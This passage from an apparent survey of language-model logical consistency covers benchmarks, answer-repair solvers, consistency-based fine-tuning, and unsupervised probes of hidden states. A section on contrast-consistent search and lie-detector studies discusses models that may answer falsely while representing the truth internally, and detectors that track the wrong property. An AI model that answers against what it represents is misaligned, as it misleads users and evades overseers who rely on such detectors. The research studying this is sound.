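*LogiConBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a different ability. A program generates groups of two to five statements and works out every way to label them true or false without a contradiction. In the first task, a model sees one labelling of a group and must decide whether it is contradictory. The strongest of the 14 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek-R1, were right 85 to 95 per cent of the time.

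In the second task, the model has to list every consistent labelling. GPT-5 did best but produced the exact list for only 34 per cent of the groups, even with three worked examples in its prompt. For groups of five statements, which have 32 possible labellings, it succeeded 16 per cent of the time, and most other models almost never did. The third task in *LogiConBench* is closer to ordinary use, because the models write new statements that must fit together. With two groups of facts, 83 per cent of GPT-5's combinations were consistent, compared with 38 per cent for five groups.

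The next table shows the best model in each benchmark and what it had to do to pass.

| Benchmark | Best model | Condition for a pass | Accuracy on single questions | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRTBench | o4-mini | All five answers correct | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| LGMT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two answers the same | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| LGMT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both answers correct | 73.5% | 61.0% |
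| ConsistencyBench | GPT-4.1 | Consistent answers across a set | 83.0% | 46.7% |
| LogiConBench, listing task | GPT-5 | Every consistent labelling listed, no others | n/a | 34% |

How often a model contradicts itself depends most on how difficult the questions are. o4-mini, which was tested on both CRTBench and LGMT, answered 98.6 per cent of CRTBench's original questions correctly but only 69.4 per cent of LGMT's. When a model is uncertain about the original problem, a change in wording is more likely to change its answer. This is why o4-mini got all five versions right in 96.9 per cent of CRTBench families but gave inconsistent answers on more than a fifth of LGMT's pairs.

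The wording also differs. CRTBench uses short templates with familiar facts about rain, dogs and cats. A language model translated LGMT's rewritten sentences from formulas, and they can be awkward. In one pair, "southeast of Baku" becomes "x bears relation SoutheastOf to baku". A model may get such a sentence wrong because of its wording rather than its logic.

LogiConBench's first two tasks test whether a model can find contradictions among statements that someone else has labelled, without taking a position of its own, so the benchmark's figures don't measure how often a model contradicts itself. A model could do well on these tasks and still answer related questions inconsistently when it sees them one at a time. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests for this with 3,200 groups of questions in which a model may accept the premises separately and then deny the conclusion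 that follows from them.

The newest model named in any of the four benchmarks is GPT-5.4, so their figures are weak evidence about models released since mid-2026. Research on later models addresses related questions. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested how models interpret "not" when a prompt leaves its exact meaning open. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol defaulted to the same reading, while three smaller open-weight models were each inconsistent in how they read it.

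*Into the Unknown* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade research submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5 per cent of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7 per cent. The inputs were identical each time, so these results measure noise. They suggest that a recent, capable model's answers can still vary on hard judgements, and any test of its logical consistency would have to account for that.

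### More reasoning and different prompts

The simplest remedy is to let the model reason for longer. Gu and Chen tested this on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini by changing the reasoning effort setting from "none" to "high". GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose from 60.3 to 85.4 per cent, mostly because its score on contrapositives rose from 72.4 to 94.5 per cent. Its accuracy on the original questions fell slightly, from 98.9 to 96.0 per cent.

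GPT-5.4 stayed at exactly 86.6 per cent. It failed 47 families at both settings, but they were mostly different families.

| Kind of reasoning (50 families each) | Families failed, no reasoning | Families failed, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | 40 |
| De Morgan's laws | 0 | 0 |
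| Multi-step inference | 0 | 0 |

Quantifier questions involve words such as "all" and "some". With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in this category, and all 119 were wrong according to the benchmark. Without reasoning, it gave that answer five times. With reasoning, it abstained on 24 of the 50 original questions as well as on rewrites. Outside this category, reasoning raised family consistency from 85.7 to 97.7 per cent.

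Gu and Chen attribute the abstentions to excessive caution, but the questions may be part of the cause, because logicians disagree about some inferences with quantifiers. In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it does not imply that some unicorns are white. If any of the benchmark's questions depend on such an inference, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer, and a model that reasons for longer is more likely to identify the problem.

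A chain-of-thought prompt, which tells a model to work through the problem step by step, did much less. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 1.4 points, within the margin of error, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged at both reasoning settings. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, chain-of-thought prompts made four models contradict themselves less on deductive questions but more on abductive ones, which ask for the most likely explanation of some facts. Telling models the rules of logical equivalence also barely helped in experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues.

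Worked examples helped more in *LogiConBench*, but it is unclear what the models learned from them. Three examples raised average accuracy at spotting contradictions from 59.2 to 65.7 per cent, and adding the reasoning behind each example raised it to 67.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 26 points on pairs of statements. But without examples, GPT-4o scored only 33 per cent on those pairs, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 50. Weak logic alone does not usually produce a score that low, so GPT-4o may have misunderstood the instructions or the answer format, which the examples would have clarified.

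Asking a model each question several times and keeping the most common answer improves accuracy, but does little to make its answers to related questions consistent. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested this on 390 "case files", each a set of facts with several questions about them. DeepSeek-R1's answers were free of contradictions in 56 per cent of question sets. A step-by-step prompt raised this share to 60 per cent. Keeping the most common of 20 answers to each question raised it to 63 per cent and increased accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, but took 2.75 times as long.

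### Repairing the answers

A program can also compare a model's answers and change the ones that clash, without changing the model. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) did this with yes/no answers about animals and plants. Its program stores each answer with the model's confidence as its weight, along with weighted rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A solver then searches for the combination of true and false labels that violates the smallest total weight of answers and rules.

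Suppose a model is 0.9 confident that a pine is a plant and 0.6 confident that a pine is a vertebrate, and a rule with weight 1 forbids being both. Keeping both answers breaks the rule and incurs a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.9 for dropping "plant" and 0.6 for dropping "vertebrate", so the solver drops "vertebrate". These weights are invented, but the system did correct this mistake. Dropping "plant" would also have conflicted with the model's answer that a pine is a tree.

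Kassner and colleagues tried the method on the Macaw model with 12,525 facts. Macaw's F1 score, which penalises both accepting false statements and rejecting true ones, rose from 69.3 to 85.8 per cent, and its answers satisfied about 95 per cent of the rules that applied. The method suited Macaw because the model's main weakness was accepting false statements. It recognised about 98 per cent of the true statements, but only 54 per cent of the statements it accepted were true, so most of the clashes exposed a false statement it had accepted.

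The solver also introduced mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked those traits to cats. Together, these rules outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat", which satisfied more of the rules but made the answers less accurate.

People had to collect BeliefBank's rules by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which avoids this. The main model generates one or more answers to each question, with probabilities. An entailment model, which predicts whether one statement implies or contradicts another, then compares the answers in pairs, and a solver picks the best combination. In the paper's example, the main model's first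 choice for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. The entailment model detects the contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1 to 91.4 per cent and its consistency from 83.5 to 92.0 per cent. When Mitchell and colleagues ran the solver with the hand-collected rules, consistency was higher, at 93.4 per cent, but the F1 score was lower, at 86.2 per cent, even though people had checked the rules.

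Comparing answers in pairs would miss Macaw's contradiction about the magpie's wings, which appears only when all three answers are compared. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) shows that no number of pairwise checks can guarantee that a whole set is consistent. In the worst case, the number of checks needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the size of the set. The paper proposes splitting a set into parts to search for the smallest group of conflicting statements, which works well in practice but doesn't remove this exponential worst case.

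Consistency-Guided Decoding, introduced with ConsistencyBench, applies the same idea to newer models. It uses an entailment model to find contradictions between a model's answers and then repairs them. In *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, it raised the share of consistent sets by 6.6 points on average across 17 models, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so the repairs corrected more answers than they spoiled. Even the best model had started at 46.7 per cent consistency, so an average gain of 6.6 points leaves most of the problem unsolved.

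A similarly named method, CGD-PD, handles the three labels that claim verification uses. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that negation swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "unknown" unchanged. Its procedure has up to five steps.

1. The program asks the model to label a statement and, separately, its negation. If the labels fit together and are not both "unknown", it returns the statement's label.
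2. If either label is "unknown", it asks about that side again. The model must name the missing fact if it still can't decide.
3. If one side now has a firm label and the other does not, the program derives the missing label from the firm one.
4. If both are still "unknown", it asks two yes/no questions: do the premises imply the statement, and do they imply its negation? It gives a firm label only if exactly one answer is "yes".
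5. If both sides have firm labels that contradict each other, the model sees both and chooses between the two consistent possibilities.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 204 FOLIO problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 63.7 to 68.1 per cent (nine more problems correct) and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2 to 49.0 per cent (14 more). This took an average of 4.4 model calls per problem for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude, instead of one.

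Claude had more room to improve than usual because it had answered "unknown" to three quarters of the problems, when that was the right answer to only a third. The procedure cut that share to 59 per cent, but the number of undecidable problems to which Claude gave a firm answer also rose, from 13 to 21. For a fact-checker, that means more verdicts that the evidence does not justify. GPT-5.2 made eight such mistakes both before and after the procedure.

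Some of the improvement might come from calling the model more times. Extra calls don't always help, since an earlier version of the method made three calls per problem and was no more accurate than a single call. But Huang and colleagues did not compare the final version with a majority vote over the same number of calls, and they acknowledge that this comparison is needed. They also gave the models formulas instead of English sentences so that adding "not" could never be ambiguous, as it can be in ordinary claims.

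The procedure returns one label and derives the other by rule, so the two are always consistent, and only accuracy can show whether the choice was good. It also doesn't store its results, so if a user asks about the negation an hour later, it runs again and may return labels that contradict the earlier ones.

A system with a memory can avoid that. *LogicVault* updates the BeliefBank idea by translating each of a model's answers into logic and checking it against all earlier ones. When it finds a contradiction, it shows the model the smallest set of conflicting statements and prompts it for a correction. Salla and colleagues use almost the same procedure on their case files. The model gets two attempts to resolve a conflict, then the program changes the model's latest answer to "unknown".

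With these repairs, DeepSeek-R1's answers were free of contradictions in 94 per cent of question sets, up from 56 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. Answering took 1.55 times as long. The models answered "unknown" about as often as before, so that answer does not explain the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because a second table in the paper puts DeepSeek-R1's accuracy before the repairs at 68 per cent and its consistency at 62 per cent.

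Voting reached 86 per cent accuracy with the same model, one point more than the repairs, but left contradictions in more than a third of the sets. A user who needs only single answers would gain nothing but speed from the repairs in this test. The repairs are more useful to someone who has to combine the answers, for example to plan a schedule or build a case.

The solver in this system also starts with the facts of the case in logical form, so it can reject an answer that contradicts the evidence as well as one that contradicts another answer. This is rare in claim verification, where evidence usually comes as plain text that a model would first have to translate into logic. Even on these purpose-built cases, when Salla and colleagues had people check 100 of the model's translations of its answers into logic, 8 contained mistakes.

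## Does a consistent answer deserve more trust?

A consistent answer usually deserves more trust than an inconsistent one, but how much more depends on how often the model gets both a claim and its variant wrong. Consistency is weaker evidence of correctness than a contradiction is of error, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

If a model contradicts itself when giving yes/no answers to a claim and its negation, exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so the share of contradictory pairs sets a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 claims and their negations through a model and finds 120 contradictory pairs. At least 120 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, so the error rate is at least 6 per cent, half the inconsistency rate of 12 per cent. The inconsistency rate doesn't set a useful upper limit, because the model may have got both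 answers wrong in any of the other 880 pairs. If the model can also answer "not enough information", both answers in a contradictory pair may be wrong, but the lower limit still holds.

A contradiction does not show which answer is wrong. If the model is equally accurate on claims and negations, its answer to the original claim is right in exactly half of the contradictory pairs, which is no better than a coin toss. The newspaper would do better to give those claims to a person and keep the model's answers to the rest.

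### When mistakes coincide

In the earlier example, the model is 90 per cent accurate on claims and on their negations. If its mistakes are independent, it gets both answers right in 81 of 100 pairs and both wrong in 1, so 81 of the 82 consistent pairs, or 98.8 per cent, are right. If the mistakes always coincide, every pair is consistent and only 90 per cent are right, so checking for consistency gives the newspaper no reason to trust an answer more.

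| How the mistakes fall | Consistency | Consistent pairs that are right | Wrong answers to claims that a contradiction exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same pair | 80% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Independently | 82% | 98.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Half of them in the same pair | 90% | 94.4% | 5 of 10 |
| Always in the same pair | 100% | 90% | 0 of 10 |

Accuracy is 90 per cent in every row. As consistency rises, each consistent answer becomes less trustworthy and more of the mistakes go unnoticed. Training that makes mistakes coincide therefore raises the consistency score but makes it less useful for detecting mistakes. When accuracy stays the same, consistency can rise only if more mistakes coincide, as the formula for its limits showed.

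Agreement also means less when the model is less accurate. If a model is 60 per cent accurate and its mistakes are independent, a consistent pair of answers is right only 69 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent accuracy, this falls to 31 per cent, so agreement makes the answer more likely to be wrong.

Published results suggest that a model's mistakes on different versions of a question often coincide. In the finance test by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, the models answered 91.3 per cent of the original questions correctly. By their counts, the models were right 94.2 per cent of the time when their answers to the rewordings were consistent, and 66.0 per cent of the time when they were not. Inconsistency was a useful warning, but consistent answers were only about three points more accurate than answers overall. On the logic problems in LGMT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 73.5 per cent of the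 time overall and 77.0 per cent of the time when it gave the same answer to both versions. If its mistakes had been independent and it had been equally accurate on both versions, its accuracy when the answers matched would have been at least 88 per cent.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied mistakes that a model repeats every time. Each model answered each question once with its most likely words and 15 more times with some randomness, and the researchers looked for questions where all 16 answers were wrong in the same way. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes than smaller ones, but about as many fully consistent mistakes, or slightly more. The test repeats each question without varying it, so it does not show that the same mistakes would survive a paraphrase or a negation, though many probably would.

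Tan and colleagues then tried to detect both consistent and inconsistent mistakes. They scored each detector by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a detector that measures how much the answers vary in meaning scored 0.88 on inconsistent mistakes and 0.46 on consistent ones. The 0.46 follows almost by definition, because the researchers had selected the consistent mistakes for answers that did not vary. But a classifier trained on labelled examples to use the model's internal signals also did worse on consistent mistakes, scoring 0.79 instead of 0.92.

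A second model can help to detect a model's consistent mistakes, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a fully consistent mistake, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one on only 9.6 per cent. When Tan and colleagues let the classifier also use a second model's internal signals, its score on Llama-3.1-8B's consistent mistakes rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposes a version that needs no labelled examples. It measures how improbable the words of the first model's answer are according to a second model, and is meant to catch wrong answers that the first model gives with certainty.

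### Can consistency find the truth?

A model can reverse every answer and still pass every paraphrase and negation test, as the earlier example of swapped labels showed. We therefore cannot use these tests to determine which of two opposite sets of answers is correct, if either is.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) nevertheless tried to use consistency to find out what a model has learned about the truth, even when its answers are false. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers normally train probes on labelled examples, but Burns and colleagues trained theirs without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps.

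1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's hidden state for each statement. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train the probe to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.
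4. Answer a new question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checking whether the result is above 0.5.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after an adjustment that made them choose both options equally often. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers in front of the questions, which cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect, so the unusual text may simply have confused the model, although the result looks like that of a model that gives false answers while its hidden states still carry the right ones.

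The reversal problem appears in step 4. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one, replacing each with one minus itself leaves the formula in step 3 unchanged. The method therefore sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried treating each group as the true one on the test questions and reported the better result. This requires correct labels, and it means a probe can never score below 50 per cent.

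They also described how to use conjunctions to tell which group is false. Joining a statement from one group to a statement from the other with "and" produces a false statement, because one of the two is false. The group to which the probe assigns this conjunction must therefore be the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method work without labels.

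Testing conjunctions can rule out a fully reversed set of answers, but not a consistent set of beliefs that includes false ones. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked, and rejects every statement that conflicts with this, could satisfy all the rules for "not", "and" and "or". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, because doing so helps them predict what different people will write. A probe that found one of these sets would pass the same consistency tests as a probe that found the truth.

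Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make a similar argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They suggest that a probe might detect whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" instead of whether it is true. That example works only if the true statements in the data are widely known. If a true statement is obscure, the probe would reject both the statement and its negation, and the first term of the formula would penalise the probe. Their other example, "believed by most people", is harder to rule out, at least where most people have an opinion.

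Farquhar and colleagues proved the stronger result that a probe can score perfectly on the training formula by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. The probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with the property, and the opposite to the rest. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the formula are zero, the best possible score. The proof does not show that training will find such probes.

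Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and trained probes on the hidden states of Chinchilla-70B to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt stated that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes might only have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the last word of the prompt.

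Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without adding anything to the text. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b with plain factual statements and their negations. The probes scored well on the formula but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the model's last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a "not" and 0.04 to statements with one, although about half of each kind were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction in step 2 should have prevented.

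It is also unclear how much the consistency formula contributed to the original success. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that finds the main difference between the two statements' hidden states, without requiring their probabilities to add up to one. It was right 70.1 per cent of the time, about one percentage point less than the original method. Most of that success may have come from constructing pairs that differ only in their answer.

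Later research is more encouraging about the hidden states themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann had also trained probes with labels, but most of those trained only on statements without a negation did worse than chance on negated ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on eight Llama models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). The probes worked on negated statements for none of six topics with Llama-2-7B, but for all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, although Bao and colleagues counted any result above chance as a success. Their probes also needed labels, so the results do not show that consistency alone is enough to find the truth.

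Labels don't fully solve the problem either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduced datasets in which truth was negatively correlated with some other property. Many existing lie detectors followed the other property, such as whether the model had complied with an instruction or how likely its response was.

### Do more consistent models give better answers?

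Another approach is to measure consistency and accuracy separately and check whether they rise together. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the source of the preference-cycle test described earlier, did this for ten models that compared summaries, documents or events in pairs. Models with fewer cycles gave steadier answers when asked the same question repeatedly. This is evidence of robustness, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

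They also report how often each model agreed with human judges. The table gives the correlations with human agreement across the ten models, calculated from the published scores for answers without step-by-step reasoning.

| Kind of consistency | Summaries | Documents | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when the two items swap places | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Opposite choice when the question is reversed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
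| No cycles among five items | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.63 could easily be due to chance, so only the first two figures in the top row stand out. They do so because a model that tends to pick whichever item comes first will change its choice when the items swap places, and will be wrong in one of the two orders. Reversing the question, such as by asking which item is worse instead of which is better, is the closest of the three to negating a claim, and consistency under this change correlates only weakly with human agreement.

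Consistency can also fall as accuracy rises. When Liu and colleagues asked Deepseek-chat-v2 to reason step by step about the summaries, its agreement with people rose from 72.7 to 74.9 per cent, while the share of five-item groups without a cycle fell from 93.1 to 79.4 per cent. They also used five models' comparisons to rank summaries. The quality of the rankings followed the models' agreement with people much more closely than it followed how few cycles they had, although Liu and colleagues argue that fewer cycles make the rankings better. Mistral-7B had the second-fewest cycles but produced the worst rankings.

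Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because a more accurate model will usually be more consistent too. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. It tests whether a model's beliefs stay the same as its context grows longer. Making models larger did not by itself make their beliefs more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with that training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that a model's beliefs can be consistent even when its answers look less so, which is a reason not to use a score for logical consistency as a measure of belief consistency, or the reverse.

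Caspar Oesterheld tested consistency as a measure of competence in philosophy, which has no agreed list of correct answers. In a small preliminary experiment, he had models rate 398 critiques of arguments, then compared those ratings with the ones they gave slightly reworded versions of the same critiques. He sampled each rating 20 to 40 times and corrected for random variation. He also divided the result by how much the model's ratings varied overall, because a model that gave every critique the same rating would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

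Oesterheld found that, across 32 models, those with more consistent ratings also tended to rate critiques better, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation dropped to 0.19, which could be chance, when he included one extremely inconsistent model. General ability could explain much of this, since stronger models may be better at both, so he also compared 116 combinations of prompts and randomness settings for a single model, GPT 5 Nano. The correlation was 0.24, which is unlikely to be chance but means that consistency accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how well the model rated critiques. For an older model, Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03. Choosing the most consistent prompt would therefore be a poor way to find the best one.

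One possible safeguard against a model's inconsistency is to ask it a question in several ways and follow the majority answer. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* with OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot. OpenVLA's makers had trained it on a single wording of each task. On one set of ten tasks, it succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time with that wording but 47.6 per cent with a paraphrase.

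The researchers then gave the model three paraphrases at every step and carried out whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two, a kind of majority vote. The model succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, not clearly better than with one paraphrase. When the original wording was one of four versions, the rate was 68.8 per cent, still well below the result for the original wording alone. Voting did not clearly help a stronger version of the model on the same tasks. One of the researchers later judged that about a third of the paraphrases had changed the task, but leaving those out did not materially change how much paraphrasing lowered the success rate.

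Their explanation treats each answer as the correct one plus a bias that depends on the wording, plus random noise. If we average K answers, the expected squared error is the square of the average bias plus 1/K times the average variance of the noise. Averaging four answers therefore cuts the noise term to a quarter but doesn't remove any bias that the wordings share. Similarly, if a fact-checking model misreads a piece of evidence however the claim is worded, it will make the same mistake on all five paraphrases of a claim, and the majority vote will be wrong. Majority votes used as training labels have the same weakness.

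Further training on reworded instructions worked much better for the robot. After that training, paraphrasing an instruction no longer lowered its success rate. A version that had the same extra training with the original wording still lost 32 points when instructions were paraphrased.

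## What does fine-tuning on correctly labelled variants achieve?

In the main experiments, fine-tuning on correctly labelled variants made small models more accurate, and much of the consistency they gained came from that accuracy. The models improved most on the kinds of variant in their training data and less reliably on other kinds. It is harder to tell whether the variants helped because of their logical relation to the claims or because they were extra training examples.

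### How ProToCo turns one labelled claim into four examples

Zeng and Gao designed their method, ProToCo, for situations in which people have labelled only a few claims. It has five steps.

1. Turn each claim into a question of the form "Suppose [evidence]. Can we infer [claim]?" The possible answers are "Yes" for supported, "No" for refuted and "Maybe" for not enough information.
2. Fine-tune the model on these questions and their labels, as a warm-up.
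3. Create three variants of each question by putting "it is true that", "it is unclear that" or "it is false that" in front of the claim.
4. Derive the answer to each variant from the claim's label, using the table below.
5. Continue the fine-tuning on the variants.

| Label of the claim | Claim alone | "it is true that" | "it is unclear that" | "it is false that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Yes | Yes | No | No |
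| Not enough information | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Refuted | No | No | No | Yes |

In the main experiment, Zeng and Gao used four claims for each label. These 12 claims yield 36 variants, whose correct answers are "Yes" 12 times, "Maybe" 8 times and "No" 16 times, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. It also can't learn to answer "No" whenever it sees "it is false that", because the answers to those variants are evenly divided among the three labels. The "it is unclear that" variants are less balanced, since their answers are never "Maybe" and are "No" twice as often as "Yes".

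Balanced labels matter because a model can otherwise learn to give the most common label instead of learning the task. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), about 90 per cent of the training statements were false, and after ordinary fine-tuning the model tended to call any statement false.

During training, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its output gets further from the correct answer. ProToCo adds three losses. Suppose the correct answer is "Yes" and the model gives probability 0.5 to "Yes", 0.2 to "Maybe", 0.1 to "No" and 0.2 to all other words. If each answer is a single token, the losses are as follows.

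- The language-modelling loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. It falls as "Yes" becomes more likely.
- The classification loss considers only the three permitted answers. "Yes" has 0.5 of their combined 0.8, a share of 0.625, so the loss is −ln 0.625 = 0.47.
- The unlikelihood loss penalises probability on the wrong answers. It is the average of −ln(1 − 0.2) and −ln(1 − 0.1), which is 0.16.

The total loss is 1.33. Each loss depends on the answer to only one question, so the model gets no direct reward for answering a claim and its variant consistently. The logical relation between the two affects training only through the labels, which makes ProToCo ordinary supervised training on a larger set of examples.

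The model, T-Few, has three billion parameters. ProToCo freezes them and trains only the scaling numbers mentioned earlier. Some of these numbers scale the signals that carry information between tokens, and others scale intermediate results within a layer's calculations.

### What the variants added

Zeng and Gao tested ProToCo with gold evidence on FEVER, SciFACT and VitaminC. SciFACT contains scientific claims written by experts. VitaminC pairs claims with nearly identical pieces of evidence, one supporting the claim and the other contradicting it. The score is macro-F1, the average of the three labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table gives averages over four random draws of the 12 claims, with standard deviations in brackets.

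| Dataset | T-Few, no labelled claims | T-Few, 12 labelled claims | ProToCo, same 12 claims plus variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFACT | 0.305 (0.03) | 0.382 (0.05) | 0.498 (0.03) |
| FEVER | 0.433 (0.01) | 0.851 (0.06) | 0.891 (0.03) |
| VitaminC | 0.400 (0.00) | 0.489 (0.09) | 0.520 (0.05) |

On FEVER, most of the improvement came from the 12 labelled claims, and the variants added only 0.04. FEVER has no gold evidence for "not enough information" claims, so Zeng and Gao paired each one with a random Wikipedia sentence. Such a sentence will usually be unrelated to the claim, which makes that label easy to recognise.

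Only the gain on SciFACT is clearly larger than the noise. With four draws, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.03 on SciFACT and FEVER and 0.05 on VitaminC. The gain is about four times the standard error on SciFACT but less than one standard error on VitaminC. Both methods used the same draws, so comparing them draw by draw would have been a more sensitive test, but Zeng and Gao report only averages and standard deviations. The standard deviations fell on all three datasets, which suggests that the variants make the result depend less on which 12 claims are in the training set.

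Zeng and Gao also varied the number of labelled claims from 1 to 16 per label. ProToCo stayed ahead throughout, but its lead shrank on FEVER and VitaminC as the number grew. On SciFACT, it still had a modest lead at 16. They suggest that consistency training helps most with unfamiliar material, since the model had probably seen text like Wikipedia's before. The lead may also have shrunk because variants substitute for labelled claims, and so help less when there are more labelled claims.

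The title of their paper asks whether this training is better than taking the most common of several sampled answers. With three labelled claims, ProToCo's F1 on FEVER was 0.774, compared with 0.358 for majority voting over 20 answers. But the voting used a different model, OPT-6.7B, which lacked T-Few's earlier training on many language tasks. Voting with T-Few would have been a fairer comparison.

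All these scores measure how well the model judges claims. Zeng and Gao report no consistency score, so the experiment doesn't show whether ProToCo's model contradicts itself less often than T-Few.

### Better logic or more examples?

ProToCo's model trained on 48 examples and the model it was compared with trained on 12, so the gain might come from the larger number alone. T-Few also trains on 48 examples when it has 16 labelled claims per label. Zeng and Gao plot its score in that setting, but they do not discuss how it compares with ProToCo's score at four claims per label. A more useful control would keep the same 12 claims and add 36 rewordings that leave the label unchanged. T-Few's training already varies the wording of the question at random, so variety in wording is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but without such a control nobody can separate the effect of the negations from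 the effect of extra examples.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) controls for the amount of training data. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, which is close to claim verification. People made small edits to existing examples that changed the correct label. Adding the edited examples helped models with new kinds of text, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. The edited examples also sometimes made models less robust on difficult cases.

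This is a good argument against paying people to write variants if writing new examples takes them just as long. It is a weaker argument against ProToCo, which generates variants automatically from templates. Variants would still be worth using when there are no more labelled claims, even if each one teaches the model less than a new labelled claim would.

The model may also need few examples because it already has the information and only has to learn to use it in its answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of six open-weight models, using statements with and without a negation. The classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even where a model's answers did not use that information. The answers improved after post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Something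 similar might explain how 12 claims could double T-Few's F1 on FEVER.

However, what a model learns from correct labels may not carry over to other kinds of text. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a model's fine-tuning data to teach it to judge whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it systematically mistook human-written chat messages for AI-written ones and vice versa.

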